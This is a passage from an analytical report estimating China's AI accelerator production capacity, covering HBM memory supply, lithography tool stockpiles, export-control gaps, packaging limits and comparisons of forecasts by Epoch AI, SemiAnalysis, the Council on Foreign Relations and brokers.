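For accelerators as a whole, the supply elasticity is hard to estimate because demand and costs have risen together. When only demand rises, the market moves along its supply curve, and we can measure the elasticity from the changes in price and quantity. Higher costs and new capacity shift the curve itself, in opposite directions. The next table uses invented numbers to show how much these shifts can distort the estimate. In every row, the true supply elasticity is 0.5, and buyers want 1% fewer accelerators for each 1% rise in price.

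| What changes | Price | Output | Output ÷ price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand rises 30% | +20% | +10% | 0.5 |
| Demand rises 30%, costs rise 20% | +27% | +3% | 0.12 |
| Demand rises 60%, planned factories add 30% to supply | +20% | +40% | 2 |

Only the first row gives the right answer. In 2026, China has had all three changes at once, and its stockpile of foreign memory has also been shrinking.

Measuring the elasticity would require a change that raises demand for Chinese accelerators without affecting their costs. The US rule of November 2026 does not isolate demand in this way. It should raise demand for domestic accelerators, because it restricts large-scale rental of foreign computing power to Chinese companies. 经济观察报 reports that Chinese technology companies had planned or built overseas training clusters with nearly 100,000 accelerators in total, and that some have now paused or changed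 their projects. But the rule also sends designers of phone and car chips to SMIC, which makes wafers harder to get. Any change in accelerator output in 2027 will reflect both effects.

### How much more would a higher price bring?

The following estimates are judgments rather than measurements. They describe how much more companies would make with a lasting price rise than without one.

| Time after the price rise | Accelerators with HBM | Accelerators without HBM |
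|---|---|---|
| Up to six months | Close to 0 | Low |
| One to two years | 0.2 to 1 | Probably above 1 if Huawei makes fewer phone chips |
| Three years or more | Above 1 if CXMT can get the tools | Above 1 if SMIC can get the tools |

In the first six months, Huawei can finish chips it already has the parts for, but its foreign memory is running out, and turning new memory wafers into accelerators takes about five months. Huawei may be able to raise output of the 950PR more if it has spare logic dies, since CXMT makes plenty of ordinary memory.

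Smuggling can respond to a higher price sooner than a factory can, but it is cumbersome. Stan describes one route, in which packaging firms outside China attach HBM to processors that are too weak for any data centre. Couriers carry the packages into mainland China, where workshops heat them to soften the solder and remove the memory. Many stacks crack or warp. A higher price pays for more couriers and more breakage, but smugglers also have to compete with Nvidia and other buyers for the HBM.

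The range of 0.2 to 1 for one to two years comes from varying the elasticity of HBM supply in the formula, while keeping HBM's 40% share and the invented numbers for logic dies and other inputs. An HBM elasticity of 0.1 gives an *E* of 0.24, and 0.5 gives 1.0. The lower figure is plausible if CXMT keeps struggling with yields and earning more from ordinary memory than from HBM. The higher one would require CXMT to convert lines quickly, smugglers to bring in much more HBM, or both. Nobody has measured the elasticity of HBM supply, so the true figure for accelerators could lie outside the range.

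Without HBM, Huawei's output depends on how many wafers it takes from phones. If Huawei makes 40 million phones with processors from these wafers, moving 1% of the wafers to the 950PR would add about 25,000 950PRs a year after packaging losses, or 3.3% of the 750,000 planned for 2026. If Huawei gave up 3% of its phones in response to a 10% higher price, its 950PR output would rise by about 10%, so the elasticity would be about 1. Huawei could also get more chips from each wafer by selling partly defective dies in slower versions, as 经济观察报 says designers generally do. A smaller designer has no phone wafers to move and can't easily outbid SMIC's established customers, so its elasticity is probably much lower.

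Over three years or more, CXMT's large ordinary memory business becomes an advantage. At most 30,000 of its roughly 350,000 DRAM wafers a month will be for HBM at the end of 2026, so converting another 1% of the total would increase HBM wafers by about 12%. If a 10% higher HBM price were enough to cause that conversion, the supply elasticity of HBM would be 1.2, high enough to raise the supply elasticity of accelerators well above 1. But CXMT needs tools for each line it converts, and SMIC needs them for each new line. Zhao Haijun, SMIC's co-chief executive, said in November that popular tools now take 16 to 24 months to arrive.

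Output can grow quickly even if supply responds little to price, because much of the planned expansion at CXMT and SMIC comes from government policy and from investments made before the latest price rises. But with such a weak response, another surge in demand would mostly raise prices at first. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, expects computing power in China to be scarcest in 2027 and 2028, about when tools ordered now would start to produce chips.

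## How fast can China add tools, fabs and packaging lines?

Tools ordered at the end of 2026 for a logic fab or HBM line will probably add nothing to accelerator output before mid-2029. Growth until then depends mostly on tools already in China or on order. Packaging lines take less time to set up, but each of Huawei's later chips will need far more packaging capacity.

### From order to output

The table gives rough lead times. It uses Zhao Haijun's 16 to 24 months for popular tools, CRN Asia's nine to twelve months for a new memory line to reach meaningful yields, and Epoch AI's five months from memory wafer to accelerator. The other numbers are assumptions. A company can put up the building while it waits for the tools.

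| | Logic fab | HBM line | Packaging line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for tools | 16–24 months | 16–24 months | 6–12 months |
| Installing them and raising yields | 12–18 months | 9–12 months | 3–6 months |
| Turning the first good output into accelerators | 5 months | 5 months | 1–2 months |
| Total | 33–47 months | 30–41 months | 10–20 months |
| Total with tools already in storage | 17–23 months | 14–17 months | 4–8 months |

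A complete set of tools in storage saves well over a year on a logic or HBM line. But a line can't run until the last essential tool arrives. SMIC has already had trouble with this because it bought some key machines before the supporting ones.

Chinese toolmakers can fill some of the gaps. They have record orders that extend into 2027, according to *China's chip equipment makers ride record AI orders into 2027* (Li, 2026). The suppliers that benefit make tools for etching, deposition, cleaning and electroplating. Li warns that slow component deliveries could hold these toolmakers back, so extra spending may lengthen their order backlog before it adds many machines.

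### How China stockpiled foreign tools

Patel and colleagues describe how Chinese buyers use the gaps between US, Dutch and Japanese export rules for chipmaking tools. The United States usually exempts Dutch and Japanese companies from its tool controls because their governments have their own. Those governments often take about six months to match a new US rule, and sometimes they never do. In the meantime, Chinese companies rush to order years' worth of equipment, and Japanese toolmakers charge extra for fast delivery. Neither the Netherlands nor Japan has matching controls on re-exports, so a restricted machine can also reach China through a third country.

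The rules also allow the sale of some machines that can make advanced chips. One is the NXT:1980, an immersion scanner from the Dutch company ASML. Immersion scanners are DUV machines that project the pattern through a film of water to print finer lines. Patel and colleagues say the NXT:1980 can make 7 nm-class logic, yet in September 2025 ASML could sell it to China, including to some SMIC sites.

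CXMT could still buy leading-edge tools for making through-silicon vias from Japanese suppliers at the time. It had also stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024 because it expected Washington to blacklist it, though Washington didn't. US rules restrict the Korean company Hanmi's machines for bonding HBM3 dies, but Patel and colleagues think older machines can do the job more slowly at little extra cost.

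CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* attributes China's 7 nm chips to ASML machines that Chinese companies stockpiled before the restrictions. Shilov's *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* (2026) cites a count of 343 immersion scanners, including 270 from ASML that can make 7 nm chips. *Lithography War* (2026), by the lithography engineer @lithos_graphein, gives a similar figure of 350 but describes the scanners as in operation, and only scanners still in storage can add capacity. At least some are in storage, since CXMT and the flash-memory maker YMTC reportedly have enough ASML machines for three years of expansion (TNW, *China’s answer to ASML runs on Zeiss lenses, Financial Times reports*).

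China has far more scanners than its advanced logic needs. A scanner that exposes 250 wafers an hour and runs productively 70% of the time would make 126,000 exposures a month. If each wafer needs 80 exposures, as in the earlier example, one scanner can support about 1,600 wafer starts per month (wspm). SMIC would then need about 29 scanners for the 45,000 wspm that Patel and colleagues estimate for 2025, and 51 for the 80,000 they expect in 2027. Even if SMIC needs twice as many, the total is well below 270 scanners.

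Most of China's scanners must therefore be making memory and older logic chips, and chipmakers could move some of them to 7 nm work. The number of scanners probably won't limit advanced logic production for several years, as long as the machines keep running. SMIC is more likely to run short of other tools. Its scanners also can't print much finer lines than they do now.

### The MATCH Act and the question of servicing

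Congress is considering the MATCH Act, which would close many of the gaps. It would ban sales of immersion scanners to China, and it names SMIC, Hua Hong, CXMT, Huawei and YMTC as restricted companies. A House committee approved it in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough*. By late November the act was part of the Senate's defence bill, in a version that would also stop ASML from servicing scanners it has already sold.

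The bill was not yet law on 4 December. People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) reports that the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise". The Dutch foreign minister and the EU's trade commissioner also objected. People's Daily is Chinese state media, but EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (2026) also reports the Dutch resistance.

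The bill would give allies 150 days to align their rules, according to EconoTimes. That is long enough for another Chinese buying rush, but ASML's output would limit how many immersion scanners China could buy. ASML expects to ship only about 130 in 2026, or about 53 in 150 days, split among customers worldwide. China could not stockpile scanners as it did HBM in December 2024, when Samsung shipped it 7 million stacks in a month.

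A ban on servicing would hurt chip production sooner than a ban on sales. If losing ASML's engineers and parts cut the time China's scanners spend on productive work from 70% to 50%, China would lose 29% of its scanner capacity, the equivalent of about 100 machines. The size of this drop in productive time is a guess, because Chinese engineers could do some of the maintenance and second-hand dealers might have parts.

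ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, says the MATCH Act would speed up Chinese competitors (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). ASML has an obvious interest in saying so, since IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion of its sales are at risk. But @lithos_graphein, who wants the West to keep its lead, makes the same argument more specifically. If ASML had to leave China, the state-backed toolmaker Shanghai Aishengna could take over maintenance, take scanners apart and collect operating data that even the factories using them can't see now. ASML uses that data to improve its machines.

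Both effects could be real, but losing servicing would hurt output within a year or two, while better Chinese scanners would take much longer to develop. The loss of servicing therefore looks more important for accelerator production up to 2030.

### Chinese lithography machines

China now has a domestic immersion scanner that chipmakers are testing and an EUV prototype that has not made any chips, but neither is a production tool yet.

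*SMIC tests domestically developed immersion tool* (van Gerven, 2025) reports that SMIC began testing an immersion scanner from the Shanghai company Yuliangsheng in September 2025. The scanner is built for 28 nm chips and could reach 7 nm with multipatterning. In July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed Shanghai company had started making immersion scanners. The company's targets are about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware. In September, TNW cited the Financial Times as reporting that Yuliangsheng expects to make 12 by the end of 2026.

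These machines may overlap, so adding the numbers could count some twice. TNW earlier reported that Shanghai Aishengna was absorbing Yuliangsheng's team, and the Financial Times describes Yuliangsheng as a spin-off from SiCarrier, a toolmaker linked to Huawei. The term "mass production" also overstates an output of five machines a year.

Twenty scanners a year could matter for advanced logic, which needs few of them. Even at half the speed of an ASML machine, 20 scanners could in principle support about 16,000 wspm at 7 nm. Output would still be small compared with ASML's 130 a year, and at 20 a year China would need 17 years to replace its present fleet.

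SMIC and other chipmakers have bought Chinese DUV lithography machines to test, but still use ASML's for production. According to TrendForce, a new DUV machine typically needs at least a year of adjustments before it is stable enough for production. All About Industries reports Chinese claims that the Chinese scanner is comparable to a model ASML introduced in 2008, while UBS puts Chinese lithography at about ASML's level in 2004. Chipmakers may first use the Chinese machines for layers that need less accuracy, which would free ASML scanners for the finest layers.

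The supply of lenses could also limit production. Two people told the Financial Times that Yuliangsheng's machine uses projection lenses from the German company Zeiss. Zeiss says it sells such lenses only to ASML, and industry insiders think Yuliangsheng's could have come from the second-hand market in China. If so, Yuliangsheng can't make many scanners until a Chinese supplier replaces Zeiss. Huawei's investment arm has backed a possible replacement, Fujian Zhiqi Photonics, and a maker of light sources, the other component in which China lags.

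Tom's Hardware reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, doesn't expect Chinese immersion lithography to reach commercial scale until the mid-2030s. @lithos_graphein also rejects estimates of 2030, pointing out that Japan's Nikon makes immersion scanners as good as ASML's and still can't get them into advanced factories. Nikon's experience may not apply to China, because the government and Huawei can push Chinese chipmakers to accept a worse machine, and under a ban those chipmakers would have no alternative.

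EUV is much further away. According to StratNews Global's account of a Reuters investigation, engineers in Shenzhen have built a prototype, partly from components of older ASML machines, and the government wants it to produce working chips by 2028. Asia Times reports that the prototype generates EUV light and that Reuters' sources considered 2030 more realistic. In August, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) still described it as a prototype that had produced no chips. Richard Yu, who heads Huawei's consumer business, confirmed in October that China is developing EUV lithography, according to *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (WinFuture, 2026).

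Producing working chips with a Chinese EUV machine would be only a first step toward volume production. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* notes that an EUV machine has more than 100,000 components and that ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers. Chinese EUV machines are very unlikely to add to accelerator output before 2030.

### Huawei's own fabs

Huawei is trying to reduce its dependence on SMIC by building its own fabs. SemiAnalysis estimated in autumn 2024 that Huawei would spend $7.3 billion on chipmaking tools that year, 27% more than the year before. That would make it the world's fourth-largest buyer, two years after it bought almost none. Its spending over the two years would total about $13 billion, which seems inconsistent with the "over $9B" that Patel and colleagues later gave for its purchases. Huawei works through many related companies,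 so the two figures may cover different ones.

Either amount could buy a lot of capacity. On the rough assumption that tools for a 7 nm-class fab cost $250 million per 1,000 wspm, $7.3 billion would equip a fab for 29,000 wspm. But some of the tools went to engineers who take them apart to copy them, and others may have gone to fabs that make memory or older chips.

Much of the copying happens at SiCarrier, which Patel and colleagues say Huawei created for this purpose. Huawei denies any affiliation. SiCarrier had raised $2.8 billion by September 2025, and Patel and colleagues say the money is going into fabs that work only for Huawei and are staffed by Huawei employees.

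According to a Financial Times report cited by TrendForce, one fab for Huawei's AI chips would start production by the end of 2025 and two more in 2026, as part of a plan to triple China's output of AI processors in a year. Some reports cited by Patel and colleagues suggested that the three fabs together could make more than SMIC.

There is little public sign of that in December 2026. By the earlier estimate, shipments of Chinese accelerators will grow by about half this year. Shipment counts would leave out dies that are waiting for memory, so the fabs could be producing more than the counts show. But chip designers are still competing for SMIC's wafers, and ICTIME's Lin Meibing expects substantial new capacity only in the second half of 2027. TNW reports that Huawei is testing Yuliangsheng's scanner on its own production lines, so some lines exist, though probably still at low volume.

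### Could packaging become the next limit?

To assemble an accelerator, a packaging company places the logic dies and HBM stacks on an interposer, joins them with thousands of tiny solder bumps and mounts the assembly on a base similar to a circuit board. Every part has to survive the heat of soldering and lie flat enough for all the bumps to connect.

Packaging doesn't seem to limit output today. Patel and colleagues give no capacity or yield for JCET or Tongfu, so it is hard to tell how much they and SJ Semiconductor could handle together. At its current yields, CXMT might make 9.3 million stacks for 2028, enough for 2.3 million packages of four stacks. If an interposer for the 950DT measures 1,500 mm², about 30 fit on a wafer, so those packages would take roughly 6,500 interposer wafers a month.

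Larger packages will make this harder. Huawei plans for the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, to have four times the performance of the 950, but Epoch AI expects the SMIC process it will probably use to be only 20% denser. Unless Huawei improves the design or the clock speed, the 970 will need about 3.3 times as much logic silicon (4 ÷ 1.2), or about seven dies the size of the 950's.

The next table assumes that the 970 has eight memory stacks and that each part has the same chance of surviving assembly. The 950DT has two logic dies and four stacks, so a package yield of 80% means that each part survives 96.3% of the time.

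| | 950DT | 970 |
|---|---|---|
| Logic dies and stacks per package | 6 | 15 |
| Package yield | 80% | 57% |
| Interposer area | 1,500 mm² | 4,000 mm² |
| Working packages per interposer wafer | 24 | 4 |
| Computing power per interposer wafer (950DT = 100) | 100 | 67 |

A packaging line would therefore produce only a sixth as many 970s as 950DTs, and those 970s would have about two-thirds of the 950DTs' total computing power. Each failed 970 would also waste far more silicon and memory than a failed 950DT. Packaging could easily become the tightest limit on output around 2028, when CXMT should have more memory to sell. This limit would probably be temporary, because packaging lines are quick to set up and China can buy most of the tools.

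### Hybrid bonding and its tools

Huawei's longer-term plans depend on hybrid bonding, which joins stacked dies without solder. Epoch AI lists the tools this requires and notes whether export controls cover them.

| Step | Main foreign suppliers | Controlled? |
|---|---|---|
| Etching holes for vias | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Lam yes, Tokyo Electron no |
| Lining and filling the vias | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Yes |
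| Grinding wafers thin | DISCO, Accretech | Few restrictions |
| Cutting wafers into dies | DISCO, Panasonic and others | No |
| Gluing wafers to carriers and aligning them | SUSS MicroTec, EV Group and others | No |
| Bonding wafer to wafer | EV Group | No |
| Bonding tested dies to a wafer | Besi, Applied Materials | No |
| Checking alignment and finding defects | KLA, Onto Innovation, Camtek | No |

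Chinese companies can buy tools for most steps of the process, including bonding. Epoch AI says the controls on the remaining steps make it harder to raise yields and to stack three or more layers, which are both already hard problems. The table supports the claim about stacking better than the claim about yields. Signals pass through a middle layer using vias, and making those is a controlled step, but the inspection tools that engineers use to raise yields are not controlled.

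Chinese companies seem to be buying hybrid bonders. China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch company that leads in die-to-wafer bonders, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. Besi also sells other packaging machines, so this is only a rough sign of demand for hybrid bonding. The Chinese toolmaker Naura presented its own hybrid bonder in March 2026.

### LogicFolding

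Huawei plans to stack logic dies using LogicFolding, which splits a block of circuitry between two bonded layers so that some signals travel a short distance up or down instead of along a long wire across the die. Huawei says its partly folded Kirin phone processor of 2026 has 54% more transistors per square millimetre, uses 41% less power and reaches a 13% higher peak clock speed. It calculates density by dividing the number of transistors in both layers by the area of one, and it aims to match the density of a 1.4 nm process this way in 2031.

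LogicFolding doesn't shrink the transistors, so a folded chip needs as much silicon as a flat one with the same number of transistors. Huawei can fit more computing power into each package, but not get more computing power from each SMIC wafer.

It can also waste silicon. If a factory bonds whole wafers without sorting out the bad dies, both dies in a stack have to work by luck. With *A* as the area of one die and *D* as the defect density, the yield of a two-layer stack is

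exp(−*AD*) × exp(−*AD*) = exp(−2*AD*)

which is the same as for a single flat die with twice the area. The table uses the earlier defect density of 0.26 per cm², at which 70% of Kirin dies work, and leaves out bonding failures.

| Size of each die | Die yield | Yield of untested two-layer stacks | Working stacks from two wafers, untested | Working stacks from two wafers, tested first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
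| 137 mm² (Kirin 9020) | 70% | 49% | 225 | 321 |
| 400 mm² (like the 950's) | 35% | 12% | 18 | 50 |
| 800 mm² (near the maximum) | 12% | 2% | 1 | 8 |

Testing dies before stacking them helps large dies most, but the factory then has to cut them out and place them one at a time. Spare cores would also help. Huawei still has good reason to start with phones, because heat from the inner layer of a stack is hard to remove, and a phone processor produces perhaps 10 watts while an Ascend produces hundreds.

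Huawei plans to release three more generations of folded phone chips before its first folded accelerator, the Ascend 990, in 2030. Nvidia is expected to stack logic in 2028 on a 1.6 nm-class process.

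## How much could China make by 2028 and 2030?

In 2028, Huawei will probably make accelerators equivalent to between 600,000 and 1.7 million H100s (H100e), not counting any that use smuggled memory. Its 2026 output is roughly 880,000 H100e, so output could nearly double, or it could fall once the foreign stockpile is gone. Most of the uncertainty comes from how much HBM CXMT makes and how much of it works. Estimates for 2030 are much less certain. An optimistic one is 12 to 18 million H100e, but reaching that would require an enormous expansion of Chinese memory production.

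### Epoch AI's forecast for 2028

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could make just under 1 million H100e in 2028 using only Chinese HBM, about 1% of Nvidia's expected output. The estimate excludes the stockpile, smuggled stacks and chips like the 950PR that use slower memory. It uses Wang and colleagues' forecast of CXMT's HBM capacity, which reaches 100,000 wafers a month at the end of 2028. Even at the extremes of Epoch's confidence intervals, Nvidia makes more than 20 times as much as Huawei.

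By then, Huawei's main HBM chip should be the Ascend 960. It has about the computing power of one H100, so Huawei would also be making about a million chips. ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026) reports that the 960DT, the version for training and generating answers, has 288 GB of memory. The table's 2028 figures for units and memory are calculated from these specifications.

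| Huawei's output with Chinese HBM | 2026 | 2028 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 240,000 | about 950,000 | 4 times |
| H100e | 120,000 | about 950,000 | 8 times |
| Memory in finished chips | 23 million GB | about 270 million GB | 12 times |

Memory grows fastest because each 960DT has three times as much as the small 950DT and only twice the computing power.

Huawei has changed its plans since Epoch AI made this forecast. It now plans to launch the 960DT in early 2027 and a second version, the 960PR, in the third quarter, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, puts the 960DT three quarters ahead of schedule and notes that Huawei admitted supply can't keep up with demand.

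The earlier launch may reduce output in 2027, because the memory for 300,000 small 950DTs is enough for only 100,000 960DTs, which together have two-thirds of the computing power. The 960PR could instead increase output. If it uses slower memory, as the 950PR does, 750,000 chips would add about 760,000 H100e that the forecast leaves out.

### Why Nvidia's lead only halves

Epoch AI splits Nvidia's lead over Huawei's domestically supported output into the amount of usable HBM each company has and what each does with a gigabyte of it:

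lead in computing power = lead in usable HBM × lead in computing power per gigabyte

The same calculation works for memory bandwidth.

| Nvidia's lead over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing power | 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200 times | 11 × 9 ≈ 100 times |
| Bandwidth per gigabyte | 0.96 times | 2.9 times |
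| Total bandwidth | 71 times | 32 times |

Nvidia's lead in usable HBM shrinks because CXMT and XMC add wafers quickly from a very low base and waste fewer of them. Nvidia's supply grows but less than doubles over the two years, while Huawei's grows twelvefold.

Most of that gain disappears in the second row, because Nvidia's chips will have more computing power per gigabyte of memory, while the 960 has less than the small 950DT. If Huawei kept its 2026 ratio of computing power to memory, Nvidia's lead in 2028 would be about 66-fold instead of 100-fold, but Huawei's chips would have less memory for large models.

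Nvidia's 2028 ratio is partly a guess. Epoch AI assumes that the Rubin Ultra, Nvidia's main chip that year, will have 256 GB of memory, but Nvidia may choose a different amount. With 512 GB per chip, Nvidia could make only half as many chips from the same memory, and its lead in computing power would fall to about 50 times.

Measured by bandwidth, Huawei's output rises from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028. This is the better measure for generating text.

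### What if Huawei smuggled ten times as much?

In another scenario, Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it gets from Chinese factories. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei would then produce about 11 million H100e, or 11% of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI calls this amount of smuggling implausibly large, since the memory would cost over $40 billion even at $15 a gigabyte.

At current black-market prices, the whole flow would cost far more, roughly $300 billion to $450 billion. This assumes that the $4,000 unit of HBM3E Stan describes is a stack of 24 to 36 GB, which puts the price at $110 to $170 a gigabyte. Smugglers would also have to divert about 40% of the world's HBM, since Epoch AI expects Nvidia to use 44%, only slightly more than this scenario gives Huawei.

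Smuggling smaller amounts of HBM is more realistic. If Huawei smuggled as much as it got from Chinese factories, its output would still double, to about 2 million H100e.

### Could output reach 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030?

For 2030, Epoch AI assumes that Chinese companies have enough factories for 2 million DRAM wafers a month by the end of the year and use 30% of them for HBM. That would be 600,000 HBM wafers a month, 18 times the capacity expected at the end of 2026. On these assumptions, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100e, or 12% to 18% of what Nvidia is expected to make in 2028. Epoch AI calls this a rough calculation and one scenario among several.

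The amount of memory would have to grow four- to sixfold from 2028. The rest of the increase comes from a threefold rise in computing power per gigabyte, as newer chips replace the 960. Tom's Hardware gives the 970's planned specifications, and the 980's are Epoch AI's guesses.

| Chip | H100e | Memory | H100e per terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 960 | 1.0 | 288 GB | 3.5 |
| Ascend 970 | 2.0 | 288 GB | 7.0 |
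| Ascend 980 | 4.0 | 384 GB | 10.5 |

If the 980 had 576 GB instead, the 2030 estimate would fall by a third.

The forecast's DRAM capacity also looks too high. Epoch AI cites estimates of 1.4 million wafers a month for all of China at the end of 2030. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reports that CXMT's known projects would raise its capacity to just over 600,000. The next table scales the forecast to each figure and keeps everything else the same.

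| DRAM wafers a month, end of 2030 | Used for HBM | Huawei's output |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 600,000 | 12–18 million H100e |
| 1.4 million | 420,000 | 8–13 million H100e |
| 600,000 (CXMT's known projects) | 180,000 | 4–5 million H100e |

Memory might no longer be the limit at such volumes. A 980 has eight times the computing power of a 950. If SMIC's process is 20% denser by then, each 980 needs about 13 dies the size of the 950's. Even if only a fifth of packages fail, making 3 to 4.5 million 980s would take 80,000 to 125,000 SMIC wafers a month at a die yield of 35%, or 50,000 to 75,000 at 58%. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have capacity for 80,000 wafers a month across all its advanced products in 2027. Huawei could therefore reach the optimistic total only if SMIC improves its yields or expands greatly, and if packaging companies can reliably assemble packages this large.

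### The Council on Foreign Relations forecast

*China's AI Chip Deficit* (McGuire, Council on Foreign Relations, December 2025) takes a simpler approach. McGuire, a former US official who supports export controls, starts from estimates of Huawei's 2025 output and assumes rapid growth. His high case is double his median case. The table also shows the equivalent computing power.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
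|---|---|---|---|
| Median case, units | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| Median case, H100e | 300,000 | 640,000 | 1.0 million |
| High case, units | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| High case, H100e | 610,000 | 1.3 million | 2.0 million |
| High case as a share of Nvidia's output | 5% | 4% | 2% |

Computing power grows more slowly than units because the mix shifts from the 910C to the weaker 950. Huawei's output falls relative to Nvidia's because McGuire expects Nvidia to sell 50% more chips each year, from 4.5 million in 2025 to about 10 million in 2027, and each new generation is much more powerful. He uses peak speeds and leaves out other chip designers, and he thinks correcting for both would widen the American lead.

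These numbers don't come from a model of wafers or memory. McGuire does discuss wafers in an interview, ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*. His generous assumptions are that 30% of dies and 75% of packages work, and that half of China's advanced wafers go to Ascend chips. With 80,000 advanced wafers a month, that would be enough for 7.7 million Ascend 950s a year. His less generous assumptions are that 10% of dies and 50% of packages work, and that a quarter of the wafers go to Ascend, which would give about 860,000 from the same number of wafers. His forecasts for 2027 fall within that range, but it is too wide to support any of them.

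Memory supply is a better test of how many accelerators Huawei can make. CXMT's expected 2027 output would give Huawei enough HBM for about 780,000 small 950DTs at current yields, or 1.6 million at a 50% yield. Huawei can therefore reach the median case of 2 million in 2027 only with foreign HBM or a large number of 950PRs. The high case of 4 million would need far more of both.

### The higher forecasts

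The broker Bernstein has the most optimistic forecast of any major research firm. Aigazine reports that Bernstein expects Chinese companies to supply $39 billion of AI chips in 2027 and $91 billion in 2028, when it expects Chinese demand to be $88 billion. *Chinese semiconductor thread II*, a forum post by gotodistance that repeats more of the forecast, gives $19 billion for 2026, so supply would grow almost fivefold in two years. Zuhair's headline, *China's AI Chip Output Is Expected to Far Exceed Domestic Demand*, overstates the 2028 surplus, which is only 3% of demand.

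Dollars are hard to convert into chips when prices are changing this fast. At September 2026 prices, $91 billion buys 1.2 million H100e of the 950DT or 3.9 million H100e of the 950PR. The lower number is not much higher than Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei alone. But Bernstein probably has more chips in mind, because it expected supply to catch up with demand and push prices down.

An earlier report by the same broker, Bernstein's *中国AI芯片大报告*, explains some of the reasoning. Bernstein expects growth to come from better Chinese chips and a rapid expansion of 7 nm capacity, and it identifies chip factories and advanced packaging as the main bottlenecks in 2025. If memory is the main bottleneck instead, adding 7 nm capacity will raise output much less than the report suggests.

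Morgan Stanley expects China's AI chip market to reach $67 billion in 2030, with Chinese companies supplying 86% of it, according to Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China's AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout*. That is about $58 billion from Chinese suppliers, well below even Bernstein's figure for 2028. Their figures for 2026 differ by only about $2 billion.

Forecasts of China's self-sufficiency can also mislead about volume, because a country that can't import chips can have a very high share of domestic chips and still have few of them. TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) forecasts that Chinese chips will take nearly 90% of the country's high-end market in 2026, a year of severe shortage.

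*Escape Velocity* (2026), an essay by the technology consultancy Futurum, argues that China will have enough memory and computing power by 2028 that US controls will no longer matter. It does not forecast unit output, and it agrees that HBM limits Chinese output. Its main evidence on memory is that CXMT's quarterly revenue grew about twentyfold between early 2023 and late 2025. But almost all of that revenue came from ordinary DRAM, and much of the growth came from higher prices. The essay also puts CXMT's shipments of memory equivalent to HBM3E in 2026, whereas Downing found no volume production.

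No identifiable company statement or analyst's model supports some commentators' claim that China will start 150,000 HBM wafers a month by late 2027. The closest support is a report in the Korean newspaper MK, relayed by Wccftech, that CXMT planned to use 20% of its capacity, or about 60,000 wafers a month, for HBM3.

Reaching 150,000 wafers a month for HBM in 2027 also looks unrealistic. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to have 55,000 at the end of that year, and to add about 70,000 wafers a month of DRAM capacity of all kinds during the year. Even if CXMT used all the new capacity for HBM, it would have to convert another 50,000 wafers a month from ordinary memory, which is currently more profitable. Epoch AI extrapolates that HBM's share of CXMT's wafers will rise to 26% in 2029, which would be about 150,000 wafers a month if CXMT's total capacity were 600,000 by then.

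### How did earlier forecasts do?

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei would make fewer accelerators in 2026 unless it got more foreign HBM. But Huawei shipped 572,000 in the first half of 2026, nearly twice what they thought Chinese HBM could support for the whole year. This table compares their forecast with Epoch AI's estimate for 2026.

| Memory | Forecast made in 2025 | Estimate for 2026 |
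|---|---|---|
| Chinese HBM | 250,000–300,000 units | 240,000 units |
| Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | None | 510,000 units |
| Slower memory | None | 750,000 units |
| Total | 250,000–300,000 units | 1.5 million units |

The forecast's largest error was leaving out slower memory, which Huawei used in the 950PR. It also had the foreign stockpile running out by the end of 2025. The forecast applied only if Huawei had no more foreign HBM, so Huawei's use of leftover and smuggled stacks doesn't strictly contradict it.

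They were right about HBM itself. Huawei will probably make fewer accelerators with HBM in 2026 than in 2025, and the year's price rises show that there was a shortage. If anything, they were too optimistic, since CXMT's delays may leave Huawei with enough Chinese HBM for only about 80,000 accelerators in 2026.

Patel and colleagues' forecast for ordinary DRAM was too low. They expected CXMT to have capacity for 257,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 490,000 in 2030. Nine months later, Wang and colleagues, at the same research firm, expected 350,000 by the end of 2026 and 500,000 by the end of 2028. CXMT has added factory space faster than expected but has taken longer than expected to learn to make HBM.

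McGuire's estimate for 2025 was too low. He called 800,000 units a very aggressive assumption, double the highest public estimates, but IDC later counted 812,000. He seems to have mixed up two years. He cites SemiAnalysis as expecting 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025, but its forecast, by Patel and colleagues, was 805,000 for that year and 250,000 to 300,000 for 2026. The likely total for 2026, 1.2 to 1.5 million, is between his two cases and closer to his median case.

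### What the 2028 total depends on

Huawei's 2028 output with Chinese HBM can be approximated as

H100e = 3.5 × *W* × *Y* × (*s* + 0.1)

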